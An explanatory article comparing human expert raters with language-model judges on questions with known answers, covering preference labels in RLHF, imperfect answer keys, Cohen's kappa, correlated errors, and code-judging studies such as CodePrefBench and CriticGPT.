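# Human experts versus language-model judges on questions with known answers

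## What is being compared, and what counts as a known answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce far more text and code than people can check by hand. Their developers still need to know which answers are right, or which of two answers is better. On hard subjects, they have mostly paid people with professional training in the subject, such as physicians, scientists and programmers, to judge the answers. These people are called expert raters. Increasingly, developers give the same task to another language model, called a judge model, which reads the question and answers and gives a verdict. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found one study of judge models in software engineering from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to early August. Opinions differ on how far a judge model can replace an expert, but where the right answer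 is known, researchers can count how often each is correct.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot twice for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A sorts the list and returns the middle element, with a friendly explanation and a comment on every line. Answer B also sorts the list, but when the list has an even number of elements, it returns the average of the two middle ones. It has no comments. A programmer, reading quickly, picks A, and a judge model picks B. Then someone runs a test suite, which is a set of inputs paired with their correct outputs. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. Answer B returns 2.5 and answer A returns 3, so the programmer chose a broken function. The example is invented, and the judge model could as easily have been the one that chose wrongly. A real comparison repeats this process over many questions.

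### What the labels are for

The programmer's choice is a preference label, which records that a rater chose one of two answers. Developers use such labels to train models, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

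The usual bridge from choices to scores, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't take into account whether A works. The programmer's label raises A's score, which makes the chatbot slightly more likely to write functions that fail on even-length lists. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the labels, but they have the same problem.

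Developers also use labels to evaluate models. To find out whether a new version of a model is better, a developer can show raters its answers beside reference answers and report the win rate, which is how often the raters prefer the new version's answers.

AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work consists of because most professional work has no automatic check. In programming, a machine can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Josh Dzieza's feature on the data industry, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), gives financial analysis and advertising copy as examples of work without such a check, and reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for these descriptions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys,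 $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, a supplier of training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Judge models are much cheaper than human experts. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human-labelled comparison at about $1.30 and that of one both written and labelled by models at one to two cents. The $1.30 is based on crowd workers' pay, so it understates the cost of expert labels. A software engineer on $120 an hour who spends ten minutes on a pair of answers costs $20. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, name the cost of labels in expert domains as a bottleneck for the whole method. Even so, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference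 data as a competitive advantage, and argues that people remain essential for establishing what is true. It is harder to find out how reliable human labels are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most methodology sections in major RLHF papers omitted how often the raters agreed with one another.

### Judging is not producing, and "better" is not "correct"

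Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, and RLHF relies on this. For example, someone who can't write a function that computes the median can still see that 3 is the wrong answer for 1, 2, 3, 4.

A model can also misjudge answers to questions it can solve. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, grade answers by two weaker models to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 gradings, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct. Some of the problems were elementary ones that it solved when asked separately, but the answers it was grading had misled it. Telling it to work out the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate session, then showing it that solution as a reference answer, cut them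 to 3. A reference answer is ordinarily a worked correct answer that the rater sees while grading, but this one was the model's own and so could be wrong. The model is old and the sample tiny, but clearly neither a model's exam results nor an expert's diploma can be taken as a measure of accuracy as a judge.

A rater may choose between two answers, score a single answer, or rank several. Sometimes the rater uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met.

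Judging an answer "better" is also different from judging it "correct". *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a real preference label for two answers to a user who asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests 11. Both answers give 2, but one treats the 11 as a joke, while the other explains the difference between adding numbers and writing them side by side. The person preferred the explanation. Of 21 judge models, 19 judged the first answer funnier and 18 judged the second more rigorous. No test suite could show that this person chose wrongly. An answer key can refute a claim that an answer is correct, but "better" mixes correctness with tone, length, clarity and whatever else the rater cares about, so a rater can prefer one of two wrong answers without making a mistake.

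A choice between two answers therefore has a known correct option only when the answers differ in something an answer key can settle, as the two median functions do. The programmer might still defend choosing A because it reads better and its fault takes a minute to fix. Anyone who scores that choice as an error is assuming that the instructions put correctness first.

### Where the key comes from

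The answer key is the set of verdicts that researchers treat as correct when they score the raters. Keys differ in how much they depend on somebody's opinion.

Executed tests and proof checkers depend least on human judgment. A test suite runs the code, and a proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. How persuasive an answer sounds has no effect on either result. But people still decide what to check. A test suite for the median function that contained only lists of odd length would pass answer A, and He and colleagues point out that thorough suites take a great deal of human work. Similarly, a proof checker does not test whether the formal statement captures the question somebody meant to ask.

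Researchers can also insert an error on purpose. They take code or a scientific text that they believe to be sound, change one thing, and see who notices. They know where that error is, but the text may contain others that they missed. A planted error may also be easier to spot than the kind that people or models make by themselves.

A published result can serve as the answer key when raters judge a claim without seeing the experiment's outcome. This key still depends partly on the judgment of the original researchers, who chose the analysis and might have been mistaken. If the paper was in a judge model's training data, the model may also reproduce the result instead of evaluating the claim.

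When the known answer comes from a source record, the answer key is a document that existed before the question did. If a model summarises a patient's file and writes that the patient takes warfarin, a reader can check whether the file lists it. But records have gaps and errors, and someone has to read them, which is simple for a drug name but much harder for a statement such as "the patient is improving".

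All of these are independent keys, meaning that something other than a rater's opinion determines the correct answer. When no such key exists, researchers usually fall back on a consensus key, made from the votes of several experts or from adjudication, a second and closer review that settles disagreements. The experts may disagree a good deal. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, and differed often enough that the paper calls the task difficult even for specialists. One judge model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The model could be as good as a meteorologist, but the result would look the same if it were better than all three or made the same mistakes.

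A single expert's verdict is at the far end of the range. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports a comparison in which an independent specialist judged human and model coding of the same texts (tagging passages by theme) without knowing which was which. In 515 decisive comparisons, the specialist preferred the human version 265 times and the model's 250 times. For some themes, the specialist sided with the model even though the human coders agreed closely with one another. Either the coders shared a blind spot or the specialist had one, and there is no outside fact to settle which.

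### Accuracy, agreement and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that are true. Agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a key, give the same verdict. In the table below, which uses invented data, a programmer and a judge model each mark 100 functions as correct or incorrect, and a thorough test suite then shows which ones work.

| Programmer's verdict | Judge model's verdict | Number of functions | Of these, pass the tests |
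|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 50 | 46 |
| correct | incorrect | 20 | 4 |
| incorrect | correct | 10 | 8 |
| incorrect | incorrect | 20 | 2 |

The programmer and the judge model give the same verdict on 50 + 20 of the 100 functions, so they agree 70% of the time. The programmer is correct on 70 functions, accepting 50 working ones (46 + 4) and rejecting 20 broken ones (2 + 18). The judge model is correct on 88, accepting 54 working functions and rejecting 34 broken ones. If the programmer's verdicts had been used as the answer key, the judge model would have scored 70% instead of 88%.

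Some of the agreement would have come about by luck. The programmer called 70% of the functions correct and the judge model 60%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would still say "correct" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the functions and "incorrect" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, or 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

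A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. When Banerjee and colleagues checked verdicts on how helpful answers were, two people agreed on 80% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. Two judge models agreed on 84%, but their kappa was 0.44. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement between the people and about 71% between the models. Chance agreement is high when most verdicts fall on the same side. Two raters who nearly always say "the first is better" will agree most of the time, even if they don't read the answers.

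Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared error. In the table, the programmer and the judge model give the same wrong answer on six functions, which raises both the raw agreement and kappa.

### Two starting points from 2023

The best-known argument for judge models rests on their agreement with human raters. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 raters, mostly graduate students whom the researchers counted as experts, cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. GPT-4 matched the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63% on the first part of the questions.

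The higher pair of figures excludes ties and every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which left 859 of 1,343 votes on the first part of the questions. More important here, the answer key consisted of the raters' own votes. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have seen something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive, and we can't tell which from the votes. None of this is a flaw for predicting what people like, which was the stated aim. But researchers still rely on the result. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), for example, cites it in support of a judge model that agreed with volunteers about as well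 as they agreed with one another.

The other early result could be checked against a matter of record, the party of US senators. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) asked GPT-4 to judge from the text alone whether a senator's message was written by a Democrat or a Republican. The 500 messages, half from each party, were posted in the two months before the 2020 election. GPT-4 beat every crowd worker and both political scientists who tried the same task, neither of whom specialised in US politics. The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), used three researchers with doctorates. They averaged 83.0% accuracy and reached 86.0% by majority vote, against 93.4% for GPT-4.

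In one message, the writer praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts thought the writer was a Democrat, presumably because they associate that party with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when asked why, cited the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg found no message for which the human raters agreed on the right party but GPT-4 chose the wrong one.

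The study provides limited evidence about judge models. The messages were public and more than two years old, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them with the senators' names attached. Guessing who wrote a message is also quite different from grading an answer, which can require finding an error in a proof, a diagnosis or a program. Nobody in the study had to do that.

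## What agreement with an imperfect key can show

A senator's party is on record, so Törnberg could count GPT-4's mistakes. When experts write the answer key, some of its answers will be wrong, and a rater who answers those items correctly will be marked wrong. Such a study therefore measures agreement with the key, and estimating accuracy from that agreement takes a little algebra and one strong assumption.

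### The ceiling set by errors in the key

Suppose every item has two possible verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect". A judge model gives the true verdict with probability *q*, and the key contains the true verdict with probability *k*. The strong assumption is that their errors are independent: a mistake in the key makes a mistake by the judge neither more nor less likely. Judge and key are then both right with probability *qk*. They are both wrong with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*), and this also counts as agreement, because with only two verdicts there is only one way to be wrong. The expected agreement is

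A = qk + (1 − q)(1 − k)

If an answer key is 90% accurate, a perfect judge scores 90% against it, and a judge that is itself 90% accurate scores 82%. A judge that copies all the key's mistakes scores 100%, although only 90% of its verdicts are correct. A score well above 90% would therefore be a warning sign that the judge shares the key's mistakes.

Solving for *q* gives

q = (A + k − 1) / (2k − 1)

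If a judge agrees with the invented key 85% of the time, its accuracy is 0.75 / 0.80, or about 94%. The judge is more accurate than the key, though a reader who took the key as the truth would think the judge was wrong on 15% of items. Agreement of 95% would give an accuracy of 0.85 / 0.80, or about 106%, which is impossible. A result like that means the key is more accurate than assumed, the sample is too small, or the errors aren't independent.

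The denominator, 2*k* − 1, is the share of a real difference in accuracy between two judges that shows up in their agreement with the key. With a 90% key, a ten-point difference in accuracy shrinks to eight points. With a 75% key it shrinks to five, and with a 50% key it disappears. Solving for *q* scales the difference back up, but it also scales up the sampling error. On 100 items, an agreement of 82% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the accuracy calculated from it with a 90% key has a standard error of about 5 points.

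Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, give a version for any number of possible verdicts. Two mistakes are less likely to match when there are more wrong verdicts to choose from, but a perfect judge's agreement with the key is still limited to *k*.

We also need to estimate *k*. If two raters have the same accuracy *p* and make independent errors, they agree at the rate *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which we can solve for *p*. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used this equation in *The Open Proof Corpus* to estimate that their proof graders were wrong about 5% of the time. The equation has a second solution, in which the graders are wrong 95% of the time, so it helps only if we already believe that they are more accurate than chance. Shared errors raise agreement and make the raters look more accurate than they are, so the estimated accuracy is best read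 as an upper limit. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) develops upper bounds of this kind for annotators whose true accuracy nobody can observe.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, fallible one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data on 261 patients with HIV. Doctors had looked for precancerous lesions by cytology, which examines loose cells, and by biopsy, which examines a piece of tissue and served as the key. According to an earlier study, biopsy finds 74% of lesions and correctly clears 91% of people without one. If biopsy is treated as always right, cytology found 65% of lesions. A correction like the one above, but handling patients with and without lesions separately, raised this estimate to 89%. Another published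 formula lowered it to 50%.

In the researchers' simulations, only one of the two formulas, the one that produced the 89% figure, recovered the true values when the tests' errors were independent. Even that formula could give impossible results when the condition was very rare or very common. Both formulas failed when the two tests tended to err on the same patients.

### One judge against a panel of experts

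Researchers often build a key from the majority vote of several experts and then ask whether the judge agrees with the experts as much as they agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge.

In an invented panel, three experts are each 85% accurate and make independent errors. Any two of them agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Their majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which happens 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9% of the time. A judge that is also 85% accurate agrees with the majority 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 80.7% of the time. The judge seems to beat the experts, 80.7% to 74.5%, although it is only as accurate as each of them. The gap arises because the majority vote removes most individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single expert.

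The judge can also look worse than it is if we score each expert against a majority that includes that expert's own vote. The expert then loses a point only when both colleagues vote the other way, and scores 87.3%.

The fair method is to remove one expert, score both that expert and the judge against the experts who remain, and repeat this for each expert in turn. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, build a test for replacing human annotators on this comparison. For the invented panel, the three methods give:

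| Comparison | Each expert | Judge of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert; judge with the majority | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Both with the majority of all three experts | 87.3% | 80.7% |
| Both with the experts who remain, averaged | 74.5% | 74.5% |

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), a study of image generators, shows the size of the effect in practice. The judge model's kappa was 0.729 against the majority of four people, but between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person separately. Pairs of people averaged 0.531. The judge was about as reliable as one annotator, but comparing 0.729 with 0.531 would make it look far better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies. The models' agreement with the students' majority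 vote was higher than their agreement with individual students by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

Papers still compare a model's agreement with the human majority to the agreement between two individual people, which favors the model. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge model chose the more persuasive of two arguments and matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 56.0% of the time. If the majority opinion of a very large panel is treated as the truth, 56% agreement between two people implies that each matches it at most about 67% of the time. The method could therefore account for up to 11 points of the 16-point gap but not the other five, so the model probably did predict the majority better than a typical person.

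The same check can count against a judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares a judge with labels combined from five experts and finds their agreement within the range for pairs of experts. On validity, one of three scores, the judge's kappa was 0.82, while the expert pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge therefore only matched the pair that agreed least, even though combined labels are easier to agree with than a single expert's.

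Dropping the items that divide the experts also raises scores. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which classified articles about political pressure on the US central bank, warns that a key limited to articles on which at least two human raters agree selects the easier cases. The majority vote of three models matched that key on 78.8% of 240 articles. The paper therefore also compares single models with single people, without dropping any articles. One model and one person agreed on 72.0% of articles, much closer to the 67% to 68% agreement between two humans.

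Even with one rater left out, a summary of the results can be uninformative. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) used the method with four graduate students and found that the model did at least as well as the student left out in 150 of 160 comparisons. That count includes ties, so it would be high if the model and the student usually gave the same label, even if the model never did better.

### When judge and key make the same mistakes

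Without the assumption of independence, agreement depends on one more quantity: *s*, the share of items on which judge and key are both wrong. For two-way verdicts,

A = q + k − 1 + 2s

If the judge's and key's errors are independent, *s*, the share of items both get wrong, is (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*). Without independence, *s* can be anywhere between zero and the smaller of the two error rates, provided those rates add up to no more than 100%. If judge and key are each 90% accurate, their agreement can be anything from 80% to 100%. A hypothetical judge that is 85% accurate and shares eight of the key's ten mistakes per 100 items would agree with the key on 91 items, one more than a perfect judge would.

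Cheng and colleagues separate this surplus from the rest of the agreement. When a new model or prompt raises agreement, accuracy has improved only if agreement rose by more than the surplus did, and nobody can measure the surplus without knowing the true answers. The researchers suggest the problem becomes minor once kappa reaches 0.5, but they base this on management research tasks. A misconception shared by experts and models could easily produce a kappa above 0.5.

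In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of comparisons, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. If each comparison had a right answer and all errors were independent, the humans would be 89% accurate and GPT-4 94%. But GPT-4 would also reach 85% agreement with an accuracy of 89% if it and a human were both wrong on three comparisons in 100 instead of one. The votes are therefore consistent with either greater accuracy or a small increase in shared errors.

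There are many reasons to expect a judge and a key-writer to make the same errors. Some items are hard for everyone. Nakamura and colleagues found that the texts on which models disagreed were largely those that divided the humans, which they attribute to ambiguous texts and coding rules. The judge and key-writer may also have the same incomplete evidence. In dentistry, researchers often test a model that reads X-rays against experts who read the same X-rays. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* points out that the experts' readings can be a good key for what is visible in the X-ray but a poor one for whether the patient has the disease. And a judge trained on textbooks may have learned the same outdated fact as the physician who wrote the key.

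*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the test used as the key. A correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' errors is enough to produce this difference.

When experts and a judge are scored against the same flawed key, its errors sometimes cancel out. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the key's and the other's were not. This is common when people compare experts with models. Experts gain an advantage if they trained in the same tradition as the key-writers, as does a judge if its suggestions went into the key.

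A model can easily influence the key it is scored against. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts, and their agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community conversations. The workers largely adopted the suggested tags, and the models' measured performance rose significantly when the researchers used the resulting labels as the key. Some of the adopted suggestions may have been improvements, but neither study had an independent key to check them against. The higher scores are not evidence that the models got anything right, because the models' own output had changed the key.

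Using several models as a panel doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models. When one model's answers were used as the key, models weaker than it scored too high and stronger ones too low.

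More recent judges have the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

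the three provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

The study does not rule out that the judges' shared errors may be errors in the key. If three flawless judges were scored against a key that is 92% accurate, each would score 92%, and their apparent errors would all fall on the items the key has wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the key's labels and found that the measured correlation barely changed, but they report this for a bank of ten weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the items. A few bad labels matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has a similar ambiguity, because its judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the human raters as possible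 causes, which its data can't separate.

Re-examining the items on which judge and key differ can correct some of the key's errors, but not the ones the judge shares. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 disputed records and found that many of the errors attributed to the models were the annotators'. But the paper also acknowledges that the annotators may have been wrong on records where the models agreed with them. The invented judge described earlier is 85% accurate and shares eight of the key's ten errors, so the two differ on nine items. A flawless review of those nine finds seven mistakes by the judge and two by the key, which raises the judge's score to 93%. Its accuracy is still 85%, but nobody reviewed the eight items on which both were wrong, so they still count as correct.

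### When one answer is much more common

Accuracy can be misleading even when the key is perfect. If 84% of the claims in a test are false, a judge that answers "false" every time without reading them is 84% accurate.

Three statistics show this. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. (Either class can be called "positive"; in a study of error detection, sensitivity would usually be the share of errors found.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The table below uses invented data to compare the judge that always answers "false" with one that reads the claims and gets 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones right.

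| Judge | Share of claims that are true | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 16% | 84% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the claims | 16% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.45 |
| Reads the claims | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Reads the claims | 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.22 |

Kappa is low for the judge that doesn't read, but it also falls from 0.60 to 0.22 for the judge that does, although this judge is equally good in all three rows. Kappa subtracts more chance agreement when one class is rarer, so kappas from datasets with different mixtures of true and false items are hard to compare. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), for example, three judge models agreed on a high percentage of items in one very lopsided category and still had low kappas. James (2026), in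 *Counting on Consensus*, recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of the disagreements along with any such coefficient.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing judges by balanced accuracy. In one of its cases, 8.3% of a model's responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most responses were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

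Their reason is that developers use judges to compare models. If one model breaks the rule more often than another, the difference that a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second. For other purposes, the equal weighting may be wrong. A hospital, for example, might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous error. The problem hardly arises when a judge chooses the better of two answers in shuffled order, because the first answer is then correct about half the time.

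Balanced accuracy is unaffected by how common each class is only if the key is right. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the effect of errors in the key. In one setting, 100 of 1,000 items are positive, and the key is right on 90% of each class. The key therefore labels 180 items as positive, of which 90 are positive and 90 are negative. A classifier that is right on 80% of each class, with errors independent of the key's, labels 72 of those 90 positives and 18 of those 90 negatives as positive. Its sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 180, or 50%. A perfect classifier would label all 90 positives and none of the 90 negatives as positive, so its sensitivity would also appear to be 50%.

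## Experiments on code, where tests or inserted bugs fix the answer

Code can be tested, which avoids most of the problems with answer keys that experts write. In 2024, two groups of researchers scored paid programmers and language models on the same code, using independent or nearly independent answer keys. The programmers were clearly better at telling a working program from a broken one. The models were better at picking the faster program, picking the safer one and finding planted bugs, though they reported many bugs that weren't there.

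### Choosing the better of two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built a benchmark called CodePrefBench. Each item is an instruction with two programs, and the rater picks one. The items with an independent key fall into three groups:

- **Correctness (660 pairs).** One program is the human-written reference solution to a short Python exercise. The other is a model's attempt that failed at least one test in an extensive suite.
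- **Efficiency (352 pairs).** Both programs work. The researchers counted how many processor instructions each one executed on a demanding input, and the lower count wins.
- **Security (207 pairs).** A static analyser, which is software that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, had found a vulnerability in one program. GPT-4o wrote a repaired version, and the researchers ran the analyser again to confirm the repair.

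The human judges were eighteen software developers. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. Three of them judged each pair of programs, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. A human vote that the two programs were equal, or an undecided answer from a model, scored half a point, the same as the average for a coin flip.

The table compares the programmers' majority with the best model in each group. Liu and colleagues report the scores and the undecided shares, and the other columns can be calculated from them.

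| Pairs | Rater | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Programmers | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Correctness | Llama-3.1-405B | 66.2% | 5.4% | 28.4% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | Programmers | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Efficiency | Mistral Large 2 | 80.9% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 81.2% |
| Security | Programmers | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |
| Security | Mistral Large 2 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

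The programmers' 59.7% on security is close to chance mostly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. In the 54 or so pairs where they chose one program as more secure, they were right about 47 times, or 87%. Still, "equally secure" is the wrong answer when only one of the programs is open to attack, and a few of their definite choices were wrong. In one pair, all three programmers preferred the less secure program. Both programs look up a running process by its number. The one they preferred passes the number to the system's command shell, so an attacker can run a command by entering it in place of the number. The other calls the lookup program directly, which prevents this.

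Their confidence did not indicate where they scored poorly. Nobody reported low confidence in any group. They reported "very high" confidence for 19.2% of security judgments and 11.3% of efficiency judgments, although they scored much lower on security. For correctness, the figure was 31.8%.

The models' near-perfect scores on security are probably due partly to how the answer key was made. A static analyser works from a list of risky functions and outdated algorithms, so a rater can often find the safer program by looking for the one that doesn't call `exec` or use the SHA-1 hash. This depends more on having read widely than on reasoning. Seven of the ten larger models scored 94% or more. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, because it left more than half of the pairs undecided, much as the programmers did. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalist programmers may lack the specialist knowledge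 needed to label code for security.

On correctness, the programmers did much better than the models, and this result is harder to explain away. All ten larger models scored between 55% and 69%. The comparison favours the programmers because it sets a majority vote of three people against one model. But if the programmers had been forced to choose and their errors were independent, a majority score of 84.9% would imply that each was right about 76% of the time, which is still higher than any model's score.

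The programmers and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. One exercise was to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The two programs differed in a single line, which set the direction of a search. The programmers agreed on the correct program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 both chose the wrong one, and each gave a false reason, such as an indexing error that could not occur. In another exercise, the program had to count lower-case letters whose character codes are odd. All three programmers overlooked the word "lower-case", but all the models that the researchers examined noticed it.

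On the correctness pairs, the programmers could test programs by hand, whereas the models could only read them. According to the programmers' notes, this was partly why they felt surer about these pairs. The models may have seen the correct programs before, because the exercises and their reference solutions were public and earlier research had found close matches to many of them in a widely used training corpus. That possibility makes the models' top score of 69% look worse.

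Each programmer spent an average of 7.8 minutes judging a pair, so three programmers spent 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues estimate that this cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage. At the $120 an hour mentioned earlier, it would cost about $47. Judging a pair with Llama-3.1-405B cost about a hundredth of the $6.10.

### Finding planted bugs

Choosing between two programs is easier than reviewing one, because the rater knows that one of the two is worse. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied reviewing. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to critique code by writing comments on particular lines, and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data.

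To create the answer key, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if reporting it in a code review. They also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without knowing about the bug. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time. ChatGPT and CriticGPT reviewed the same code. A contractor who knew about the bug then read four critiques side by side, without knowing who had written each one, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each had found the bug. No contractor rated their own critique.

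ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques and give three reasons for the shortfall, starting with the most important: contractors working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the subject (a particular Python library, for instance), and some bugs were hard to find.

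Keeping bugs that a model had missed made the test harder for models, so the selection of bugs can't explain why people did worse. CriticGPT had trained on thousands of critiques of bugs planted in the same way, but ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors. The choice of reviewers is a more serious limit, and McAleese and colleagues write that one could surely find some who would outperform the models. But the contractors were a representative sample of the people whose judgments OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, so the result is direct evidence about the quality of those judgments.

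A catch rate also doesn't measure how often a reviewer reports bugs that aren't there. Every program in this test contained a bug, so the test couldn't show how often reviewers would reject sound code. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Both models invented bugs much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In ordinary work, where much of the code is sound, false alarms could outnumber real finds, as with any test for something rare.

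The researchers therefore ran a second comparison on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already caught, which almost by definition made them easier for people to find. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, but less often than before, in 63% of comparisons.

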